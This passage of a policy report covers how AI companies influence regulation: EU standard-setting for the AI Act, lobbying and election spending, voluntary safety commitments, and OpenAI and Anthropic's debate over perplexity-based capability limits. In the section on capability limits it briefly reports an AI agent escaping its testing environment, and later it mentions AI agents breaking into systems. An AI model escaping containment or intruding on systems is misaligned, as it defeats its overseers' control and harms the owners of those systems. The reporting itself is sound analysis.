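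EU law guarantees a place in this process to four organisations, which represent consumers (ANEC), workers (ETUC), environmental groups (ECOS) and small firms (Small Business Standards, or SBS). According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), they can send experts to any working group, observe the main committee, and comment during both the enquiry and the formal vote. But they cannot vote, and they lose one of their chances to comment when a standard skips the formal vote.

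The Commission's officials cannot vote either. Seven of them follow JTC 21 as observers, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They can still influence a draft by warning the experts that the Commission would refuse to cite it. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail.

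### How size helps a company

Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting, several of them anonymously because of the confidentiality rules. They said small organisations can formally take part, but that participating is much easier for large ones.

Fees are the first obstacle. To join a national delegation, an organisation normally has to become a paying member of the national standards body. The cost is trivial for Microsoft but can exclude a small charity. ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2024) reports that Belgian environmental, social and consumer groups jointly asked their economy minister to get the national body to remove this barrier.

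A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to make very similar points, which looked like consensus until the expert realised they all had "the same line manager". Interviewees suspected that large companies also pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, and participants in a JTC 21 meeting see only a speaker's name and country.

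Staff time probably matters more than the fees. Giorgi said that gathering union feedback and taking part in the meetings was a full-time job. Someone at another non-profit said that getting access to documents alone had taken nine months. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people closely follow the work and at most five write the standards. A company that can assign an engineer to this for a year has a good chance of having that engineer help write them.

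Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They have to present the position their national body agreed on, so they can't just vote for what Microsoft wants. But one JTC 21 expert said that "the real influence is in how you say things", such as asking for clarification at the right moment.

Large companies can also supply the first draft. A working group often starts without a text and calls for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, testing for bias can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company will have to change. A policy that engineers have used may work better than one a committee invents, but everyone else then has to argue for changes to the company's text.

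In late 2024, more than a third of the standards in development at JTC 21 closely resembled ones from ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the international texts, and six of the seven worked for companies. Civil society groups that are guaranteed a place in the European process have no automatic right to attend the international meetings.

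### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented dispute in JTC 21 was over one of these international texts, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage their use and development of AI. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large technology companies pushed hard for it to become the quality management standard under the AI Act. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, had edited the international version and was also JTC 21's editor for the item.

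In ISO/IEC 42001, "risk" means risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The same expert said that the international definition would have let companies weigh measures to protect people's rights against "opportunity and profit". A company could then have followed the standard while treating a discrimination lawsuit as a cost of doing business.

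The Commission ruled the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable. JTC 21 reviewed it line by line, kept what fitted the AI Act, and wrote a European standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC may still adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for general use, but they don't intend it to give legal protection under the Act.

The large companies thus lost on an important point despite their numbers. They seem to have lost mainly because the Commission could refuse to cite the standard. A civil society group that made the same argument without the Commission's support might have failed. The dispute also delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees thought the companies wanted the delay but offered no direct evidence.

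### Counting the committee's members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whom colleagues' posts clearly described as members, and found a few more through conference profiles. In January 2025, they reported finding 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four each at Microsoft and IBM.

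The list is incomplete, since the Commission counted more than 200 experts at the time. The researchers also could not confirm every claim of membership. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act gain more from advertising a seat on JTC 21 than civil servants do, so the count may exaggerate the share of consultants, although the researchers saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online. The list is better evidence that several large companies had multiple people on the committee than of the exact balance between groups.

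The European Commission did not dispute the general picture at first. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry still had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that experts from civil society, especially in law and fundamental rights, were "clearly more numerous than for other safety regulations". Both points may be true, but the comparison sets a low bar, because few human rights lawyers have had reason to attend committees on subjects such as toy safety.

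A year later, however, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure came from a spring 2025 survey that 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered. ETUC cautions in its newsletter that the respondents may not be representative.

The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. Corporate Europe Observatory included consultants in the companies' total; without them, companies had 38 percent of the people on its list. The Commission didn't explain who counts as independent. If many consultants called themselves independent in the survey, both sides could be describing roughly the same committee and disagreeing about whom the consultants work for. Outsiders can't check this while the consultants' clients remain secret.

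### The inclusiveness task group

SBS and ETUC initiated a task group on inclusiveness within JTC 21 in January 2023. In its May 2023 request, the Commission required CEN and CENELEC to facilitate the effective participation of relevant stakeholders, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First edition of the AI standardization 'Inclusiveness' Newsletter*. An ETUC representative chairs the group, and someone from ANEC joined as co-chair in 2025. The group meets monthly, and some industry representatives and the Commission also take part.

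The group publishes the newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman. Outsiders can use it to learn, for free, which drafts are advancing and when they can comment. The group also ran the 2025 survey, which produced the first official figures on who takes part, and proposed several measures based on the results. These are useful gains in access to information, but the voting rules remain the same, and there is no public evidence that the group changed a clause in a standard.

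The organisations behind it may have more effect in the working groups. SBS runs the group that writes the standards on risk management and quality management, which gives small businesses a say in how the discussion proceeds. ANEC has experts in all five groups. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts, and Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that the votes would show whether this had any impact. JTC 21's working drafts are confidential, so researchers can't trace requests from one version to the next as they could with the Code of Practice.

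The EU pays some of the cost of taking part in standard-setting. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for their work on all standards, not just those for AI.

### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission answered that it did not hold them. A few officials can log in to the committee's online platform, but the membership list there shows only which national body appointed each expert, so the Commission didn't know whom many of the experts worked for either.

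The campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, separately from their objections to the consultants on the Code of Practice. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudswoman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for how CEN and CENELEC work. She found this hard to reconcile with rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

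The Commission replied in February 2026 that it accepted a central role in monitoring and approving standards, but not in drafting them. It gave two main reasons against opening up the process. First, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public's right to read the law doesn't extend to drafts or minutes. Second, releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

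Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission's other objection, a practical one, was that such a rule would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but not against disclosing them, because an engineer from Google can state who employs her and still explain how to test a model.

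In April, Anjinho wrote again to say that transparency remained unresolved. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

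The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration by the Commission. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. The Ombudsman cannot give binding orders, so the Commission is free to ignore them.

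The inquiry led the Commission to change how it described its role. In January 2025, the Commission said it was not responsible for the content of standards or the way CEN and CENELEC produce them. Thirteen months later, it said its role was central before, during and after the development of standards. The campaigners can reasonably claim some credit for that, although nobody has yet had to publish a list of members.

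### Where the standards stand

In February 2026, the main drafts were at very different stages:

| Draft | Subject | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Failed its enquiry vote |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | With the Commission, before enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission, before enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission |
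| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; quality of data | Experts still revising the texts |

The quality management draft was voted down because too few national bodies supported it and those that did represented too small a share of Europe's population. It also drew 1,288 comments, which the experts set aside five days in London to discuss. National bodies don't automatically approve what a working group sends them, but without the reasons behind each country's vote, we can't tell whether companies or their critics were responsible for the defeat.

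The revised version, EN 18286:2026, became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The Ombudswoman's suggestions came five weeks too late for that text, but they could still affect later ones. The EU has amended the AI Act, which will take full effect only in 2028, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). It is too early to tell whether any company has redesigned a product because of the new standard.

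## Lobbying and direct agreements between governments and companies

Companies and governments also deal with each other without the kind of public enquiry that European technical standards go through. Executives meet ministers privately, officials leave to work for developers, and companies fund research and election campaigns. Sometimes a government and a few companies negotiate a set of promises and announce the result.

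Most lobbying and direct agreements between governments and companies are legal, and governments need to hear from the companies they regulate. These dealings are hard to study because the people involved rarely publish what they said to each other.

### What counts as regulatory capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a law that companies lobbied for isn't capture if it serves the public interest. Critics sometimes use the term more broadly, for any industry influence.

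The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory concerns companies that welcome strict rules because the rules keep out new competitors. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried instead that AI companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

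The first condition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, encouraging innovation and giving communities more power. Two people could therefore agree about everything a lobbyist did and still disagree about whether it was capture.

### Seventeen interviews about influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, and people from ten think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, mostly American. They didn't contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways companies might influence policy, then asked what was missing and which mattered most for AI. The final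 list has 15 mechanisms in five groups.

| Group | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction | An executive meets a senator in private |
| Incentive shaping | Donations and gifts; private threats; revolving door | A company hires a legislator's chief of staff |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload | A company briefs officials on a product's benefits and leaves out its risks |
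| Cultural capture | Group identity; relationship networks; status | A legislator adopts the views of a chief executive whom they want to be seen with |
| Indirect capture | Academic capture; private regulator capture; public relations; media capture | A company pays for a university laboratory whose researchers later advise officials |

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other mechanism. A company can set the agenda without opposing a bill. It might run a workshop for legislators on the risks of AI and spend it on chatbots and image generators, so that nobody talks about police or military uses. Or it might publish its own safety policy before any law exists, and officials then treat the policy as the natural starting point for regulation.

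Thirteen interviews covered advocacy, which includes private meetings, dinners and panels as well as formal lobbying. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, that is a strong reason to want records of the meetings. Nine interviews covered information management, such as OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

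The most specific stories are about people moving between government and industry, known as the revolving door. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first private forum on AI. Hiring someone with the right contacts probably helps a company gain access to such meetings, but Microsoft's second representative doesn't show that Schumer changed his views.

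Companies also influence policy through the research they fund, though more slowly. Academics often need a company's money or computing power to study large models, so they can drift towards questions that are useful to that company. This concern came up in ten interviews. One expert pointed out that companies needn't pay researchers to change their views, because they can find some who already agree and give them a professorship or a place on an advisory board. Legislators would then hear more from one side even if every paper were honest.

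The counts show how many experts thought a mechanism was important. They don't measure how often companies used it or how well it worked, and showing the experts a list beforehand may have prompted some of their answers. The sample is also small and excludes the people who did the lobbying. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured, so they weren't simply repeating a complaint against industry. However, they were asked in early 2024, when the United States had very little AI policy.

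### 249 instances in 100 news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to quantify regulatory capture using news reports. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss articles about AI regulation, and used those discussions and earlier research to develop a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms. The taxonomy overlaps with much of the list by Wei and colleagues, and also has a category for evading the law, which includes ignoring existing rules, moving work to countries with weak rules, and retaliating against whistleblowers.

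They then applied the taxonomy to 100 articles. They chose 25 at random from a collection the experts had built. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods: the months around the Bletchley Park summit and the final talks on the AI Act, the Seoul summit, and the Paris summit. To select these stories, the researchers filtered more than 24,000 search results by publisher and title words, then sampled from the 181 relevant stories that remained.

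Two people labelled each article independently. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on, which left 249 instances. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained no mechanism of capture.

The most common mechanisms involved public messaging. The next most common involved ignoring antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. About half the articles also reported an argument that the researchers considered a justification for capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

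These figures are good evidence that journalists report a wide range of tactics and that the same arguments against regulation recur in different countries, but they don't reliably measure how often each tactic occurs. Lobbying appeared in ten of the experts' 25 articles but only two of the 75 from Reuters. Lobbying was surely routine in all three periods, so the difference reflects which stories people collected and what a news agency considers news. The count also misses private meetings that no reporter hears about, while a single copyright lawsuit may add several instances.

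The count is even weaker evidence that the tactics worked. To show that a tactic changed policy, the researchers would need cases where companies tried it and failed, and some idea of what officials would otherwise have done. A minister who complains about "red tape" after meeting an executive may have campaigned against red tape for years. The taxonomy also includes conduct such as hyping a technology, which could have nothing to do with a particular rule. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not establish correlations or causal effects on regulation, but they still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. The count alone doesn't support that conclusion, although other evidence might, such as the changes between drafts of the European Code of Practice that matched requests from Google and Microsoft.

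Birhane's laboratory gets its money from foundations, including MacArthur and the European AI & Society Fund, which also pay for advocacy on AI policy. This creates a much weaker conflict of interest than a grant from a developer would, but it is the same kind of dependence that the paper describes in industry-funded research.

### Lobbying budgets and election money

Lobbying spending is easier to measure than influence because companies have to declare much of it. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up entries in the EU's public lobbying register and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year, about a third more than two years earlier. Meta alone declared €10 million. These budgets cover all digital law, not just AI. In 2023, 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry,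 according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues.

In the United States, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying across all subjects in 2025. The specialist AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic reported roughly $3 million each, which is still fairly small by Washington standards.

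Election spending has grown much faster. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It favours light national rules for AI over separate state laws. It raised $125 million in 2025, and its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By February 2026, Meta had separately committed $65 million to state races.

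Supporters of stricter rules had less money. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up a network called Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards, and hoped to raise at least $50 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's advocacy arm, so the campaign for tougher regulation of AI developers also relied heavily on money from an AI developer. Anthropic may sincerely want the safeguards, but one AI company could still be paying for advertisements supporting a legislator who favoured them while the founders of another paid for advertisements against the same legislator.

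These sums don't show what the donors got in return. Donors tend to support people who already agree with them, so a legislator who received money may have voted the same way without it. Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues, but he had many interests besides AI.

Campaign money may have its largest effect on legislators who receive none. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who wanted what it considered misguided regulation. An expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Researchers who count votes would miss an official who quietly dropped a bill for fear of a well-funded opponent.

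### The White House commitments of 2023

Governments can also bargain with AI companies directly. In July 2023, the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments it had negotiated with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies joined later, bringing the total to 16. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, including with outside experts, to protect unreleased model weights, to publicly report what their models could do, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

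The administration got these promises within months, while Congress had no general AI law close to passing. Outside groups could comment in public, but only the companies and the White House could settle the wording. Some of the promises were vague. For instance, the companies promised to invest in cybersecurity without specifying how much investment would be enough.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide to grade 16 companies on the eight promises, based on what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

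The scores measure public disclosure, so a company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score badly. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but a promise gives the public little assurance if nobody outside the company can see whether it was kept. A high score also doesn't show that the commitment changed what a company did, because several of these companies were already testing their models and publishing reports on them.

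Wei and colleagues found that some experts saw these promises as a form of agenda-setting. Companies could use them to show legislators that AI development was in responsible hands. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial and that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments negotiated the next set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, for the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more followed. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China, which gave the agreement a wider reach than the White House's.

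The Seoul promises were also easier to check. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit the following February. In it, the company had to state the level at which it would consider severe risks intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks low enough.

Twelve of the twenty companies have published a framework, and these are the same twelve whose policies METR compared. The other eight missed the deadline, which outsiders can verify. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The criteria were deliberately more demanding than what the companies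 had agreed to, so a low score indicates a weak framework but not necessarily a broken commitment.

It is much harder to establish whether the companies follow their frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but published information about safety testing only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, and no official had the job of settling the dispute.

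Still, the Seoul commitments probably influenced company policy more than the White House commitments did. Several signatories had no published framework before May 2024 and produced one by the deadline. These frameworks were voluntary at first, but within about two years the EU and California legally required them from the most advanced developers. By then, companies had written the first versions themselves, which is roughly what the experts had described as agenda-setting.

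### The American accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Duball gives the accord's formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

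*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord contains four voluntary steps. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (CNA, 2026) adds that the accord includes measures on cybersecurity and biosecurity and leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

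Trump called the accord "morally binding", but earlier that day he had promised never to stifle the technology and rejected calls for guardrails. The realistic alternative to the accord was therefore probably no federal agreement for the time being. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord tried to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

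A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the force's chairs and the companies' leaders agreed on deadlines for the accord's four main goals. The companies must hire their auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

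It is too early to study compliance because the first deadline is weeks away. It will be easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but that will reveal little about the quality of the audit. Wei and colleagues list the capture of private regulators among their 15 mechanisms, and one of their interviewees worried that AI auditors lacked independence. An auditor that the company chooses and that reports to its directors has an obvious reason to avoid offending the company. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they work under legal duties and professional rules that AI auditors mostly lack.

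According to Rugaber and colleagues, some of the companies were already doing part of what the accord asks or had promised to do it. OpenAI, for example, had four outside organisations assessing its models when the deadlines were set. It could satisfy the accord without changing much by naming one of them as its auditor. The accord's influence would be clearer if a company such as Meta or xAI gave an outsider access that it had previously refused.

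### OpenAI and Anthropic discuss capability limits

The accord covers how companies control their models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more ambitious proposal to limit how capable models become across the industry, using perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss, L, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is *e*^L. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight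 options.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. He proposed that developers adopt common limits, with each promising not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

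On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made this company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that limits on superintelligence could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its testing environment, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. Shared rules would keep a cautious developer from falling behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

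Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He also argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes them capable. A company could also game the measure, and a limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

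If Kaplan is right, developers could stay under the limit while their models became steadily more dangerous. This is a substantial objection, and a diplomat at the UN dialogue probably wouldn't have raised it. The exchange also led two rivals to publish data that developers normally keep secret. Kaplan said he was responding in kind to Pachocki's disclosure. Public embarrassment might have helped too, since Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic did.

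Unlike most lobbying, this discussion took place in public. Outsiders could hardly take part on equal terms, though, because they don't have the training data, models or internal results they would need to confirm either curve. Perplexity also depends on the text a company measures it on, so two curves are comparable only if both companies use the same text. OpenAI says society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but neither company has proposed a procedure for society to do so.

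### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

At the same time, the two companies were talking to the American government about mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

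The public had learned about the problem piecemeal. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) traces the week's announcements. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to those newer standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and eight technology companies supported the call. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

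Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was after hearing about a weakness in the new standards on Monday and a warning to adopt them on Wednesday. Bitcoin fell sharply, and the shares of cybersecurity companies soared. According to the joint statement issued later, the two findings were unrelated, and the more serious one didn't affect the American government's post-quantum standards. The White House circulated the joint statement with one from Clayton, who said the companies had committed in the accord to act responsibly.

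Anthropic and OpenAI did not name any algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also moved up plans to replace their own vulnerable systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

This is about the strongest case for private dealings between companies and governments. Publishing a weakness before banks and hospitals can protect themselves would help criminals and hostile governments, so an open consultation would have defeated the purpose. For the same reason, security researchers routinely give defenders time before disclosing a flaw. The arrangement also brought in people who could act, since the NSA can issue instructions to the operators of sensitive American networks and the companies control the models.

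But it left a small group to decide how much everyone else should know. A bank outside the United States depends on the same cryptography and must now plan an expensive replacement without knowing which of its systems are most exposed. Outsiders also can't verify the assurance that there is no immediate threat, or find out whether the companies could have warned people earlier. The companies may have good answers, but outsiders can't check them without the discovery dates, which the companies have withheld.

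### When private dealings are justified

Speed is the most common argument for direct agreements. The Code of Practice took ten months to draft, and the first harmonised standard for the AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's request. The six companies had dates for their accord in a little over two months. This comparison overstates the accord's advantage, however, because the European texts spell out what companies have to do, while the accord has yet to produce its control standards. The government also obtained the White House commitments quickly, but three years later many of the companies had still not shown that they were keeping them.

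Companies' technical knowledge is a better argument for including them. Kaplan's objections to perplexity, for example, could keep a government from adopting a useless limit. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked on cybercrime. They gave legislators a mixture of helpful information and claims that suited the company. Excluding companies would remove the helpful information too, but legislators without expert staff can't easily separate it from the self-serving claims. This is why Wei and colleagues put so much weight on building technical expertise inside government.

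The people who bear the risks have no comparable access. Nobody at the signing of the accord represented workers, patients or the owners of the systems that AI agents had broken into. Elected officials are supposed to represent these people, which gives them some influence. But Brockman and Musk, two of the six company signatories, were also among the largest political donors in the country, so the president probably heard from them more clearly than from everyone else.

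Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that disclosure alone would curb industry influence. They preferred to involve other groups before a legislative proposal exists. Birhane and colleagues want binding rules for contact between government and industry, like those public health researchers recommend for tobacco companies. The comparison is imperfect because health ministries have little to learn from cigarette makers, whereas the NSA learned about the cryptographic weaknesses from AI developers.

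Secrecy can also have a time limit. The reasons for concealing a cryptographic flaw weaken once people have replaced the vulnerable systems. Governments and companies could then publish when they found the flaw, whom they told and why they waited. Neither the joint statement nor Clayton's promised such an account. There is seldom a comparable reason to keep a safety accord or a meeting about a bill secret, and officials could publish the companies' written requests the same week.

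## Public and user participation in building AI systems

Nobody at the White House signing represented the people who use AI systems, but developers can consult users without a government's help. They can interview them, test prototypes with them, or ask a sample of the public what rules a chatbot should follow. This consultation happens much closer to development decisions than a summit does, so an engineer who watches someone struggle with a prototype may be able to fix the problem the same week.

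User participation in design is older than modern AI. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) traces participatory design to workplace labour organising, where the aim was to put ordinary people on a more equal footing with designers. Commercial software companies mostly developed a milder version, consulting customers and users to make products easier to use and sell. Both versions count as participation, so a company that says it "involves stakeholders" could mean either.

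### What guidance recommends and what practitioners do

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, by Kallina, Bohné and Singh, compares the advice developers receive with what they do. The researchers first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, such as the OECD, Amnesty International and the Partnership on AI, but excluded companies' own guidance. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to shift power over decisions, particularly towards the people a system affects. The same number hoped that developers would better understand the setting in which people would use the system. The other main aims were anticipating risks (22 organisations), public understanding and trust (16) and outside scrutiny (15).

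The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, who answered most questions about one particular system they had worked on. Their reasons for involving people were largely commercial. Fifty-eight percent wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48 percent wanted to make the system easier to use, but only 11 percent wanted to give some agency to the people it affected. The groups they involved were mostly those that matter to sales:

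| Group | Practitioners who expected the system to affect it | Practitioners who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 75% | 58% |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

In the last row, 4 percent of 130 is about 5 people, and 28 percent is about 36. More precise percentages in the study's appendix work out to 37 practitioners who expected their system to affect the general public, 3 of whom had involved the public in building it.

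Kallina and colleagues conclude that developers rarely involve affected groups without commercial importance, even when they expect the system to affect those groups. The head counts support this conclusion. The researchers also tested whether practitioners who expected an effect on the public were more likely to involve it. Of those who expected an effect, 8 percent involved the public, compared with 2 percent of the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. This test is much less informative than the head counts because only five practitioners in the survey involved the public, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The overall share that involved the public, 4 percent, may also be a little low, because a company that tests a consumer app on ordinary customers would probably report involving end users, who are members of the public too.

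In the survey, 44 percent of practitioners said the developer team decides whom to involve and how, while 35 percent named top executives and 35 percent the legal team. Only 14 percent named someone responsible for ethics. The most common methods of involving people were prototype tests (42 percent) and usability tests (41 percent). Companies normally decide what a system is for before they have a prototype to test.

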